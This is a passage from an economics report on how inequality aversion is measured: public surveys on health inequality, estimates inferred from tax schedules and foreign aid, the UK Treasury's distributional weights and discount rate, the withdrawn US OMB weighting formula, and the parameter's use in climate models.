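The median of the 244 English respondents who gave usable answers was on the row for 3.5 years. Compared with programme A, this person would take four years from someone in the richest fifth to give someone in the poorest fifth another six months. This implies a γ of 10.95 and a weight of about seven on the poorest fifth. Fitting the Kolm-Pollak form to the same answers gives a weight of 6.2, which is why the English public is usually said to value health gains to the poorest six to seven times as highly as gains to the richest.

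That summary is less precise than it sounds. The reported confidence interval for γ is 10.95 to 10.95 because the median stayed on the same row whenever the researchers resampled the data. 10.95 is also the highest finite value the questionnaire can record. The weight is 3.7 one row up and infinite one row down.

About 27 per cent of the English respondents gave answers that no priority-weighted total can represent, because they wanted to limit gains to the richest fifth even when the poorest gained nothing. In two Spanish studies, more than half of respondents would have reduced the gains of both groups to make them more equal.

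Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, suspected that many such people had noticed the inequality but overlooked total health. In 2014 they invited about 60 members of the public in York to test two teaching aids. One was an animated debate between characters with rival principles, which the English survey also used. The other was an interactive questionnaire with a slider that showed how each choice affected total health and inequality. A random draw determined whether participants answered on paper or with the interactive version.

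Both aids substantially reduced the number of people who cared only about equality. After the video, the paper group still had a median γ of 10.9 and a weight of 7.0, compared with 5.4 and 2.6 in the interactive group. The slider may have introduced its own bias, since it also produced a new minority who gave no priority to the poorest.

Later surveys give some support to the lower figure. The Dutch researchers questioned 1,101 adults in June 2025 and kept only the 472 who passed checks on comprehension, consistency and speed. Their median was 5.36, which again corresponds to a weight of 2.6. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) found a median weight of 7.2, but it fell to 2.6 among the 104 people who spent at least 15 minutes on the questionnaire, not counting the video. Slow respondents are not a random sample, and Dutch views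 may differ from English ones. Still, three different ways of encouraging or selecting careful answers all produced a weight of 2.6.

American respondents were also more divided than the median suggests. A third favoured the richest fifth, 41 per cent cared so much about equality that no weight could describe their answers, and only 21 per cent were in the moderate categories that include the median. Some people at the extremes may simply have clicked the same option, A or B, all seven times.

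### Sympathy for the poor and priority for the unhealthy

In the English questionnaire, the less healthy group was also the poorest fifth. A respondent might favour that group because its members have fewer healthy years or because they have less money, but γ covers only the first reason.

The Dutch survey separated aversion to health inequality from sympathy for the poor by asking each question twice, once about unnamed groups and once about the richest and poorest fifths. The median γ was 5.36 in both versions. Among people whose answers allowed a comparison, 52 per cent made the same choice both times, 31 per cent gave more to the less healthy group when they knew it was poor, and 18 per cent gave less.

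British results vary more with the framing. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a systematic review, found 15 studies, of which eight showed aversion to health inequality, two showed none and five were mixed. One study with neutral labels produced weights of 2.8 to 3.9. Studies that compared social classes or income groups produced weights from 1 to 166. The highest came from a 2011 study by Dolan and Tsuchiya, which estimated γ at 28.9. That study used face-to-face interviews, in which people may want to appear fair, and its finer answer categories let it record more extreme values.

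### Why health gives such large parameters

A γ of 10.95 would be absurd for income, yet a weight of seven is not unusual. The weight on the worse-off person depends on the ratio between the two levels, so

γ = ln(weight) / ln(ratio of levels)

The richest fifth's 74 healthy years are only 1.19 times the poorest fifth's 62, and the logarithm of 1.19 is about 0.18. Dividing by such a small number makes γ large, so even a weight of two requires a γ of 3.9.

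| Better-off level as a multiple of the worse-off level | γ that gives a weight of 7 | Weight at γ = 10.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 (74 and 62 healthy years) | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.8 | about 2,000 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 45 million |

Someone who applied the health parameter to income would take up to $45 million from richer people to give one dollar to a person with a fifth of their income. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. An analyst who applied η = 1, a common value for income, to health would give the poorest fifth's gains a weight of only 1.19.

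The American survey shows that the parameter can change even when people's answers don't. Its median respondent switched at the same point as the English one, but the American survey assumed a gap of 14 healthy years between the richest and poorest fifths (72 and 58 years), while the English survey assumed 12. The same answer therefore gives a γ of 9.1 instead of 10.95. Shimamoto and colleagues had to guess the American gap, so part of the difference between the two countries' parameters comes from that guess. They also warn that respondents may pay little attention to the starting levels. If so, people have a weight in mind for "the poorest fifth", and γ depends mostly on the numbers in the question.

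Life satisfaction fits this pattern. A person at 9 has 4.5 times the score of a person at 2, so a weight of 2.6 on the person with the lower score corresponds to a γ of 0.64, close to Layard and Oparina's estimate of 0.62 from mean ratings. The Dutch health parameter is more than eight times as large, but both surveys imply that a gain to the worst off counts about two and a half times as much as a gain to the best off. γ also depends on where zero is set. If health meant years beyond the age of 50, the two fifths would have 24 and 12 years, and a weight of seven would need a γ of only 2.8.

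The same arithmetic limits the parameter's use within health. The figures 74 and 62 are group averages, and individual lives differ far more. At γ = 10.95, a small gain to someone who would otherwise have 10 healthy years counts nearly 8 billion times as much as the same gain to someone with 80. The Kolm-Pollak form fitted to the same survey gives a ratio of about 36,000, still far outside anything respondents considered. A parameter from this questionnaire is safe only for comparing large groups with averages roughly between 60 and 80 years.

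### Use in decisions about treatments

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how a treatment or programme changes the health of different social groups, and can combine the results in a priority-weighted total. Robson and colleagues apply their parameter to two ways of reminding people in England to attend bowel cancer screening. A universal reminder would gain 4,000 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 people, and a reminder aimed at deprived areas would gain 3,850. (A quality-adjusted life year is a year of life scaled down for ill health.) At γ = 10.95, the equally distributed equivalents are 3,260 for the universal reminder and 3,310 for the targeted one, so the targeted reminder is better. The targeted reminder becomes better at a γ of about 8. The interactive questionnaire gave a γ of 5.4, at which the universal reminder would be better, so the decision depends on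 which version of the survey one trusts.

NICE, which recommends treatments to the National Health Service in England, accepts distributional analysis, and its manual has covered such evidence since May 2025. Under its *Support document* on health inequalities, however, an analysis must not use an inequality-aversion parameter to weight one group's health more than another's. According to a journal letter by Sreeram Ramagopalan, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *HTA Inequality* (2025), NICE does not consider the evidence for such weights robust enough. NICE (2026) is now monitoring how often companies submit evidence on health inequality and what its committees do with it.

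This caution is reasonable, since British estimates of the weight range from 1 to 166. But an unweighted calculation sets γ to zero, which most respondents in these surveys reject. The committee then has to use its own judgement to give any priority to the less healthy, and outsiders cannot easily see how much it gives. Newer experiments may narrow the range by allowing for mistakes in people's answers. *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* (2026) used this approach with 115 British adults and classed 98.7 per cent as averse to inequality, compared with 82 per cent in the English survey.

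### Income and health in the same survey

Some researchers have asked the same people about both income and health. *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health* (Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei, 2020) found a higher mean parameter for income than for health among participants in Ontario. The health answers formed two clusters, with nearly half of the participants showing very little aversion, so the mean describes few of them. *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* reviews earlier studies, including one from Spain, that also found stronger aversion to inequality in income than in health.

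Costa-Font and Cowell's *Specific egalitarianism?* (2025) also reports lower inequality aversion for health than for income in England, with averages of about 0.8 for health and between 0.8 and 1.5 for income. The abstract of their 2024 working paper gives these figures the other way round. These results appear to contradict the trade-off surveys, in which health parameters of 5 to 11 exceed nearly every estimate for income.

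Much of the contradiction comes from how the numbers were calculated. Costa-Font and Cowell's working paper *Specific Egalitarianism?* (2024) describes surveys of about 2,000 people in each of two years. Respondents chose a society for an imaginary grandchild. In one society, incomes were spread evenly from £20,000 to £100,000, with an average of £60,000. In an alternative, they ran from £30,000 to £70,000, with an average of £50,000. The parameter is the percentage of income a person would give up to reduce relative inequality, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, by 1 per cent. Someone indifferent between these two societies has a parameter of 0.36, but the same indifference implies an η of about 2.7 in the Atkinson form, so the published values of 0.8 and 1.5 can't be used as η in an Atkinson formula.

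The averages also depend on an arbitrary cap. A respondent who prefers the more equal society has a parameter above 0.36. Costa-Font and Cowell capped the possible values at 10 and used the midpoint, 5.18, for their point estimates. With a cap of 5, the same answer would have counted as 2.68.

The comparison between health and income has another weakness. Two of the income alternatives offered more equality but a lower average, by £10,000 in one and £25,000 in the other. None of the four opening alternatives for health had a lower average. Compared with a society where life expectancy ranged from 40 to 80, two had a narrower range and a higher average, one had a narrower range and the same average, and one had a wider range and the same average. Choices between these can show whether people dislike inequality in health, but not how many years they would give up to reduce it. The 2016 survey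 also asked people directly whether reducing inequality mattered more than raising the total, and their answers again showed more concern about income. This supports the finding that people are more averse to inequality in income than in health, but we cannot estimate γ for either from ratings of agreement on a scale of 1 to 10.

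## Inferring a value from taxes and foreign aid

Unlike survey respondents, who lose nothing by giving a generous answer, governments commit real money when they trade total income against equality in a tax schedule or an aid budget. Economists have worked backwards from these decisions to the income inequality aversion, η, that would justify them. Two methods use taxes. One assumes that the tax schedule demands an equal sacrifice from every taxpayer, and the other assumes that it is the best schedule available. A third method uses the share of foreign aid that is lost before it reaches recipients.

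### Equal sacrifice

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that equality of taxation means equality of sacrifice. Economists usually interpret this as a rule that tax should cost everyone the same amount of utility. If Y is a person's income before tax and T is the tax on it, then

u(Y) − u(Y − T) = the same number for everyone

Suppose that an extra pound at income x adds x^(−η) to utility. When income before tax rises by a pound, both terms on the left must rise equally, or the sacrifice would change. The second term rises by less than a full pound's worth, because the taxpayer keeps only part of the pound:

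Y^(−η) = (Y − T)^(−η) × (1 − marginal tax rate)

Since (Y − T)/Y is the share of income that the person keeps, which is 1 minus the average tax rate, rearranging gives

1 − marginal tax rate = (1 − average tax rate)^η

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

For someone who pays 20 per cent of their income in tax and 30 per cent on the last pound, η is ln 0.7 / ln 0.8, or 1.6. A proportional tax, under which the two rates are equal, gives an η of 1. The next table shows what a person on £100,000 would pay under equal sacrifice if a person on £20,000 paid £2,000.

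| η | Tax on £100,000 | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £2,000 | 2% |
| 1 | £10,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | £20,400 | 20% |
| 2 | £35,700 | 36% |

Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, applied the formula to British earnings in nine tax years between 2000 and 2010. They calculated the marginal and average tax rates for a single person without children in each of 134 earnings bands, the highest of which averaged £1.94 million. Their preferred estimate of η, which weights each band by its number of taxpayers, is 1.515, but the estimate falls to 1.27 if all bands are weighted equally. This is probably because the marginal rate is constant in the top tax band while the average rate rises towards it, so the formula gives values close to 1 for very high earners.

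The preferred estimate treats National Insurance contributions as a tax. These payments once bought an entitlement to benefits, but Groom and Maddison think this link has almost disappeared. Leaving the contributions out raises the estimate to 1.63. For a person on the average production wage, η averaged 1.45 between 1948 and 2007, or 1.57 after adjusting for persistence from year to year. David Evans's estimates for 20 OECD countries range from 1 in Ireland to 1.79 in Austria.

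These figures may not measure aversion to inequality. If u is people's actual utility, the formula estimates ρ, which is how quickly money loses value to a person as they get richer. Groom and Maddison also estimated ρ from how British consumption responds to interest rates, and got 1.58. A government that believed this figure and wanted only to take the same utility from everyone would choose a tax schedule much like the British one, without giving priority to the worse off. To interpret the result as η, an analyst has to treat u as a social norm for judging taxes, as Del Campo and colleagues do.

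Equal sacrifice also conflicts with the priority-weighted total that the estimate is meant for. That total satisfies the Pareto principle, meaning it rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Suppose tax lowers two people's utility by 10 units each, and a reform would reduce the losses to 8 and 5. Both people would gain, but a strict equal-sacrifice rule would rule out the reform because their sacrifices would be unequal. The rule also doesn't cover people who receive more in benefits than they pay in tax, since their sacrifice is negative.

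Mill's maxim could also mean that everyone should lose the same proportion of their utility. *The Social Marginal Valuation of Income* (Piggott 1982) used both interpretations to infer values of η from Australian income tax. With the utility curve above, equal proportional sacrifice requires a proportional tax for every η except 1, where utility is logarithmic. An analyst can therefore infer η from a progressive schedule only by moving the zero point of utility.

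### Inverse optimum

The inverse-optimum method finds the η for which the existing tax schedule would be the best one. In optimal tax theory, a planner wants to move money from richer people to poorer ones, but higher taxes and benefits lead some people to work less. The planner stops raising a group's taxes when the loss to that group from a further increase would equal the social value of the extra revenue. To work backwards from the tax schedule to η, an analyst needs to know the size of each income group, its income before and after tax, and how strongly people respond to taxes.

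Suppose nine people in a group of ten each earn £30,000, pay £6,000 in tax and keep £24,000. The tenth is out of work and receives £8,000, so having a job makes a person £16,000 better off. Suppose also that the number of workers falls by 0.2 per cent when this gain falls by 1 per cent.

Taking another £1 from each worker reduces the gain from working by 1/16,000, which leads 0.2/16,000 of workers to stop working. Each of them costs the government £14,000, made up of £6,000 in lost tax and £8,000 in benefits. This loss averages 17.5p per worker, so the extra £1 of tax raises only 82.5p. If the schedule is optimal, a pound held by a worker must be worth 82.5p of public money.

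Giving £1 to all ten people would not change the gain from working. If having more money doesn't itself make people work less, the transfer costs exactly £1 per person, so the average weight must be 1. The weight on the person out of work is therefore 10 − 9 × 0.825, or about 2.58. This means a pound counts 3.12 times as much for that person as for a worker. Since a worker consumes three times as much, η is ln 3.12 / ln 3, or 1.04.

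The answer depends heavily on how people respond to taxes, even though the schedule is the same in every row of this table:

| Fall in the number of workers when the gain from working falls by 1% | Weight on the person out of work, relative to a worker | η |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.96 | 0.61 |
| 0.2% | 3.12 | 1.04 |
| 0.4% | 6.38 | 1.69 |

A government that left this gap in place would have to be indifferent to inequality if redistribution cost nothing, but the same benefits imply a strong aversion if redistribution is expensive.

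Nicholas Stern had studied these responses in an earlier paper, *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation*. He put the elasticity of substitution between leisure and goods at 0.4, and found that the best tax rate falls as this elasticity rises if the tax is only meant to redistribute. In *Welfare weights and the elasticity of the marginal valuation of income* (1977), he then asked what inequality aversion would fit actual income taxes. According to Groom and Maddison, Stern drew on several methods, including equal sacrifice, and favoured a value of about 2 within a possible range of 1 to 10. If one person has half of another's income, a pound for the poorer person counts twice as much as a pound for the other person at a value of 1, and 1,024 times as much at a value of 10. Stern also warned readers not to use such numbers directly in cost-benefit analysis.

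Bargain, Dolls and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Inequality Aversion across Countries When Labor Supply Responses Differ*, applied the method to 17 European countries and the United States. They studied single people without children, divided into non-workers and five equal-sized groups of workers, under tax and benefit rules from 1998 to 2005. For each country, they estimated how people respond to taxes, calculated the weights on the six groups, and then fitted the inequality-aversion parameter to those weights. They call it γ, but it applies to income after tax, so it is a value of η.

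When they assumed that people respond equally in every country, the values ran from about 0.25 in the United States, Spain and Italy to 3 in Denmark, with Greece slightly below that range. The weights behind such values, here calculated with each country's own responses, do not always look like those of a priority-weighted total:

| Country | Non-workers | Lowest-paid fifth of workers | Highest-paid fifth |
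|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 4.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| United States | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

In Germany and Britain, a pound for the lowest-paid workers appears to count for less than a pound for the highest-paid. No value of η above zero can produce this pattern, because Atkinson weights always fall as income rises. The pattern comes from the benefit rules of the time, which left low-paid workers with little more than they would have had without a job. I find it much easier to believe that these schedules were not the best available than that the governments cared least about the working poor. Bargain and colleagues suggest that the people who designed the benefits may have underestimated how strongly low earners respond to them. If we assume that nobody responds, the implied values are lower and much more alike across countries.

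The weights can also be used without assuming that the tax schedule is right. Hendren (2019), in *Efficient Welfare Weights*, interprets them as the cost to the government of delivering a dollar to people at each income level. In the example with ten people, it costs £2.58 of public money to make the person out of work £1 better off through the tax system. A project that does the same for £2 is cheaper, so even someone who objects to the tax schedule has a reason to prefer it. But on this interpretation the weights measure costs, so the evaluator still has to decide how much priority the poor should get.

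### Foreign aid

Foreign aid is a leaky transfer between countries, so the formula used to derive η from Okun's 60 per cent also applies to it. Income or consumption per head in the donor and recipient countries replaces the two families' incomes.

In 2010 Richard Tol used development aid to estimate inequality aversion between countries. He could not observe how much of the aid leaked, so he tried leaks from 0 to 95 per cent. Del Campo and colleagues collected 15 reported leaks, which average 79 per cent. With that figure, Tol's data give an inequality aversion of 0.55 for 1965 and 0.39 for 2005. They also applied the formula directly to countries that had paid for education in Zambia. The results range from 0.52 for Norway, with 89 per cent of its money lost, to 0.74 for Japan, with 94 per cent lost.

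Such large leaks produce low values of η because the gaps in consumption are so wide. The estimates for Zambia imply that people in the donor countries consumed roughly 45 to 75 times as much as Zambians. With a fiftyfold gap, an evaluator with an η of 1 would tolerate a leak of 98 per cent, and a leak of 79 per cent corresponds to an η of only 0.40.

The average leak is uncertain because 11 of the 15 reports come from a single study of education in Zambia, and the other four range from 8 to 78 per cent. If each study counts once, the average falls to about 64 per cent, which reduces η at a fiftyfold gap from 0.40 to 0.26.

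A bigger problem is that the method treats the actual leak as the largest one the donor would have accepted. A government that expected to lose 20 per cent, and never learned that it had lost 79, would have revealed an η of about 0.06. A government that knew about the leak and would have accepted a larger one has a higher η than the formula gives. Donors may also give aid partly because they benefit from a more stable world, in which case their spending doesn't only reflect a judgement about inequality.

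### A review of 435 estimates

To find out whether the methods agree, Del Campo and colleagues searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for estimates of the social value of extra consumption. The search returned 830 papers, and they read 147 in full. They ended up with 24 peer-reviewed studies, some found through citations, containing 435 estimates of η. They excluded estimates based only on saving, consumer demand or attitudes to risk. The 435 estimates are far from independent because many studies repeat one calculation for different years, countries or income bands.

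Most estimates from national taxes and income distributions lie between 1 and 2, while those from foreign aid, fines and transfers between particular people are usually below 1. Government decisions and answers to hypothetical questions gave similar results, which is some reassurance about the surveys. The type of transfer made more difference, perhaps because an identifiable loser lowers the estimate for aid, as it does in surveys. The estimation method seems to matter less than the type of transfer. Evans (2008), in *The marginal social valuation of income for the UK*, applied equal-sacrifice reasoning to fines and foreign aid, for which the review reports values of 1 or lower. The same reasoning gives about 1.5 for British income tax.

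The review found little support for values above 3, but some surveys used questions that could not detect anything higher. Nearly all of the studies concern developed countries, and nearly all measure aversion to inequality in income rather than consumption. The two values of η differ if richer people save a larger share of their income. If consumption rises by 0.8 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in income, an η of 1.5 for income corresponds to almost 1.9 for consumption.

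*The atlas of inequality aversion* (2022) gives 388 more estimates for 55 countries, ranging from 0.97 to 3.8, with 90 per cent below 2.5. It derives each value from the shape of a country's income distribution, using the mathematical condition under which the social welfare function exists. An income distribution is much weaker evidence of what a society values than a tax schedule, because wages, inheritance and luck also shape it and nobody chose it as a whole.

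### From existing policy to ethics

Even a perfect estimate of the η behind a tax schedule would only describe what a government did. Del Campo and colleagues call it a "heroic assumption" that existing policies reflect what is good. All of them could be bad, and inferring η from them would then help to perpetuate bad policy. If lobbyists for high earners won a cut in the marginal rate from 30 to 25 per cent while the average rate stayed at 20, the equal-sacrifice formula would give an η of 1.3 instead of 1.6, and an analyst who used the new figure would recommend less redistribution elsewhere. An algorithm that learned η from past decisions would have the same flaw.

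In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) add that tax schedules also depend on how much revenue the state needs, how easily people avoid tax and what is simple to administer. They therefore treat the British tax estimates as a benchmark, not a measurement of a moral parameter. They recommend a value of 1.25, which lies between those estimates and the value of 1 that many experts prefer.

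Groom and Maddison cite a partial answer to this objection: politicians have to defend tax decisions to voters, so the values behind those decisions should be considered in other areas of policy. Bargain and colleagues point out that some models of elections even predict that governments will act as if they were maximising a social welfare function. But the weights in that function come from the political process. If the median voter decides everything, for example, all the weight falls on people in the middle of the distribution, whom a priority-weighted function would not favour over the poor.

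We also cannot tell from aid figures whether a government is less averse to inequality between countries than within its own, or gives less weight to foreigners' interests. A government with an η of 1.5 that gave equal weight to everyone in the world would accept a leak of up to 99.7 per cent on aid to a country with a fiftieth of its consumption per head. If it accepts no more than 79 per cent, its η for international inequality may be only 0.40, or its η may be 1.5 everywhere but it counts a foreigner's interests at about 1.3 per cent of a citizen's.

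Del Campo and colleagues consider it ethically highly dubious to use a lower η abroad than at home, because that contradicts the principle that all human beings should be treated equally. They acknowledge that redistribution within a country may be part of a social contract that gives people a better society to live in, and that altruism towards strangers abroad may be weaker.

They give two reasons for using the evidence anyway. First, policies outside the field under study are not necessarily bad, and those made democratically may reflect what people want. Second, whatever the merits of existing policies, there is a case for applying the same η to all of them, so that benefits to the poor get the same weight in a climate programme, for instance, as in the income tax.

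The second reason is weaker than it looks, because taxes and aid imply different values of η. Suppose a rich country can spend $100 on cutting emissions, and the benefits go to a country with half its income. At η = 2, the top of the usual range for national taxes, the spending is worthwhile if the benefits are at least $25. At η = 0.5, a typical value for aid, they must be at least $71. An analyst who wants to be consistent with existing policy must first decide which policy to follow, and can't do that by looking at past decisions. Someone who thinks foreigners count as much as citizens has good reason not to use the aid estimates, since they may reflect governments' partiality towards their own citizens. But using the tax estimates would justify far more spending abroad than governments have so far been willing to fund.

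## Values used by governments and international bodies

Analysts in finance ministries rarely have to choose between inferring the parameter from the country's taxes and inferring it from its aid budget, because official guidance supplies a value. For cost-benefit analysis, this value is usually between 1 and 1.5 and describes how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to a person as they get richer (ρ). A government that weights money by ρ alone sets γ, the extra priority for people who are badly off, to zero. Bodies that publish indices of inequality and poverty have built in values from 0.25 to 2, often without readers knowing.

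### The UK Treasury's two numbers

British government departments have to follow the Treasury's Green Book when they propose significant public spending. The February 2026 edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), gives a formula for distributional weights, the multipliers that a cost-benefit analysis puts on gains and losses according to the income of the people affected:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

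The UK Treasury weights a group's gains and losses by the ratio of national median income to the group's income, raised to the power 1.3. Analysts first adjust both incomes for household size and make-up. A pound then counts as about £2.46 for a group with half the median income and 41p for a group with twice the median. The Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate of the elasticity of marginal utility of income (ρ) from a review of international evidence.

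A second value of ρ appears in the Treasury's method for comparing costs and benefits in different years, which gives less weight to gains that arrive when people are richer. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), also from February, sets the annual discount rate as

pure time preference + catastrophic risk + µ × growth in consumption

0.5% + 1% + 1.0 × 2% = 3.5%

Here µ is the elasticity of marginal utility, and the Treasury uses ρ for the sum of the first two terms. The guidance lists three estimates of µ: 1.0 from the 2003 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's own manual; 1.3 from a 2008 study by Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell; and 1.5 from Groom and Maddison, who drew partly on British taxes. The Treasury adopts 1.0 without explaining why.

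With the other terms unchanged, a benefit of £100 in 30 years is worth £36 today at µ = 1, £30 at 1.3 and £27 at 1.5.

The choice between an exponent of 1.0 and 1.3 can change which of two schemes ranks higher. Suppose one scheme brings £10 million to households on the national median income, and another, at the same cost, brings £7 million to households on three quarters of the median. The second scheme's benefits count as £10.2 million with an exponent of 1.3, so it ranks above the first, but only £9.3 million with an exponent of 1.0, so it ranks below.

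The Treasury discounts health benefits at only 1.5 per cent. It leaves out the growth term, and therefore µ, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable to people as their incomes rise. This fits the meaning of ρ, which concerns money.

### The 2026 review

The discount-rate review grew out of a wider dispute about whether the Green Book was unfair to regions outside London and the South East. Freeman and Groom quote Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, promising in January 2025 that investment in all regions would get "a fair hearing". Their review, dated 30 June 2026, covers both of the Treasury's numbers.

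Freeman and Groom use the term "elasticity of marginal utility" for the number used in discounting (ρ in this report) and "inequality aversion" for the number used in weights (η). They put the plausible range for each at 1 to 1.5 and recommend 1.25 for both, mainly for simplicity. Setting the two equal amounts to setting γ to zero, although the review presents this as harmonising two similar parameters.

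The review also states, in an error that could mislead an analyst, that at a value of 1.25 the well-being of someone with half of another person's income gets 2.4 times the weight. The 2.4 (2^1.25 ≈ 2.4) is the relative weight on an extra pound for the poorer person, and applying it to well-being would be double counting.

Raising µ from 1 to 1.25 would, on its own, have pushed the discount rate up by half a percentage point. Freeman and Groom nevertheless arrived at a lower rate, because they also cut expected growth to 1.5 per cent and subtracted 0.5 points for the possibility of rare economic disasters:

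0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They rounded this up to 2 per cent after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and international guidance. They then added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project, which gives 3 per cent.

The government has since adopted that headline rate of 3 per cent. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. HM Treasury's log of changes to *The Green Book* since 2013 records an update on 28 October 2026 to reflect the new approach to discounting, with no mention of distributional weights. Several combinations of growth, risk and µ produce a 3 per cent rate, so the elasticity cannot be inferred from the rate alone. An appraisal that uses the Treasury's exponent should therefore state both its value and the edition it comes from.

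The choice of reference income affects the weights as much as a small change in the exponent would. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to reconsider whether to use the median or the mean. If mean income were 20 per cent above the median, switching from the median to the mean would multiply every weight by 1.2^1.3, or about 1.27. This would not change the ranking of options whose costs and benefits are all weighted, but it would make weighted benefits about 27 per cent larger relative to an unweighted cost to the Treasury.

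The other choice is to give a whole group the weight of its median member. For example, a group might contain three people with incomes of £10,000, £20,000 and £60,000, in a country where the median is £30,000. Their individual weights are 4.2, 1.7 and 0.4, which average 2.1, but the group's official weight is 1.7. Using the official weight would undervalue an equal payment to all three by about a fifth, and would overvalue a payment made only to the person with £60,000 by a factor of four. Weights for towns or regions are especially prone to this error, because rich and poor people live in all of them.

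### The American formula and its withdrawal

On 9 November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the President, issued new versions of two sets of instructions. Circular A-4 dealt with regulations and Circular A-94 with public spending. Both gave agencies the option of weighting costs and benefits by income:

weight = (group's income / median income)^(−1.4)

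The weight is 0.5^(−1.4), or 2.6, for a group with half the median income and 2^(−1.4), or 0.38, for a group with twice the median. A dollar therefore counts about seven times as much for the poorer group, and the tolerable leak in a transfer from the richer group to the poorer is 86 per cent. OMB took 1.4 from research on how fast the marginal utility of income falls, so 1.4 is also a value of ρ.

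The formula applied to regulations for less than 15 months. Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, directed OMB to revoke the 2023 Circular A-4 and reinstate the version of 17 September 2003. OMB withdrew the 2023 Circular A-94 later in 2025. Under the 2003 instructions, agencies add up dollars without weights, which is equivalent to changing the formula's exponent from 1.4 to 0. They describe separately who gains and who loses.

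The economist W. Kip Viscusi was among the critics of the weights. A common objection is that regulation is a wasteful way to redistribute. Suppose a rule costs households on twice the median income $100 million and gives households on half the median $20 million of benefits. With the weights, the cost counts as $38 million and the benefit as $53 million, so the rule passes. But if the tax system could deliver the same $20 million at a cost of $40 million to the richer households, they would save $60 million and the poorer households would lose nothing.

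Defenders answer that the cheaper transfer helps nobody unless Congress enacts it. An agency deciding on a pollution rule can't change the income tax. This is a fair reply, but it does not justify the 86 per cent leak. An agency that cares about waste could cap the weights at the cost of helping the same people through taxes and benefits, which Hendren estimates.

The weights also fit badly with the way American agencies value safety. Agencies generally use one figure for the benefit of preventing a death, whatever the income of the people at risk. If people on half the median income would pay half as much as the average person for a small reduction in risk, agencies that use the common figure already value their safety at twice what they would pay. A weight of about 2.6 raises that to about 5.3 times. If richer people bear the cost, the analysis favours the poor twice, first through the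 common figure and again through the weight.

If poorer people bear the cost themselves, for example through higher prices, the weight applies to both costs and benefits and cancels out. An agency using the common figure can then approve a rule that every affected household would rather not pay for. An analyst can solve both problems by weighting what each group would actually pay. In the example, the poorer group's safety would then count 1.3 times as much as the average person's. But the agency would have to publish a lower dollar value for saving poor people's lives, which would be hard to defend in public even if the weights later reversed the difference.

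Critics add that any exponent contains a judgement, because nobody can observe how much more a dollar adds to one person's life than to another's. This is equally true of an exponent of 0. Unweighted analysis, which uses that exponent, measures benefits by what people would pay, and richer people can pay more. Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, argues (2025) that weighting corrects this by making a dollar of impact represent the same amount of well-being whoever receives it.

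Another practical objection is that agencies often don't know who will end up paying. A regulated firm may pass its costs on to customers, workers or shareholders, whose incomes differ widely. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that weighting is feasible for many federal agencies. Where it isn't, an agency can still use the unweighted total, but it won't learn any more about who gains from the rule.

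### Climate models

A climate model may use the parameter to compare only generations, or only rich and poor countries, so the value it uses may not apply to the other comparison.

The German Environment Agency uses a value of 1 when it weights climate damage in countries with different incomes. At this value, losing a given percentage of consumption is equally bad in every country, so a loss of $100 to someone who lives on $1,000 a year is as bad as a loss of $4,000 to someone who lives on $40,000. The value is for comparing people alive at the same time, and the agency intends it to represent ρ, which measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer.

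The analyst still has to decide whose money to express the total in. With an inequality-aversion parameter of 1, the damage in this example is $4,000 in the richer person's money and $100 in the poorer person's. Two agencies with the same models and ethical assumptions could therefore publish costs per tonne of carbon dioxide that differ by a factor of 40.

Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for the British government (2006) also used 1, but mainly to compare generations. William Nordhaus, who built the DICE model of the climate and the economy, used 2 in the 2007 version and 1.45 in later ones. He chose the parameter together with the rate of pure time preference to make the model match market returns on investment, so his values are not estimates of how much priority poorer generations deserve.

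The next table gives the present value of $100 of climate damage a century from now. The 1.3 per cent growth rate is roughly Stern's assumption, and the 2 per cent rate is a round figure for illustration.

| Parameters | Pure time preference | η | Growth | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $25 |
| Stern, with η raised to 2 | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $7 |
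| Nordhaus, later versions | 1.5% | 1.45 | 2% | 4.4% | $1.35 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $0.47 |

Doubling Stern's η reduces the value by almost three quarters, but much of the remaining gap with Nordhaus's value comes from differences in pure time preference and growth.

Partha Dasgupta tested Stern's values in the way that Okun's bucket tests a value for transfers, by asking what else they would require. In a simple economy where investments return 4 per cent a year and nothing else produces growth, the best share of output to save is

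(return − pure time preference) / (η × return)

With Stern's numbers, the share of output saved is 3.9/4, or 97.5 per cent. This is implausibly high, since it would leave people today to live on a fortieth of what they produce. At η = 2 the share falls to about 49 per cent, still far more than most countries save. The model exaggerates the problem because it leaves out technical progress, which makes later generations richer even if their ancestors save little and so weakens the case for saving. Dasgupta's test is still a reason to doubt that η = 1 is a cautious choice for weighing generations against each other.

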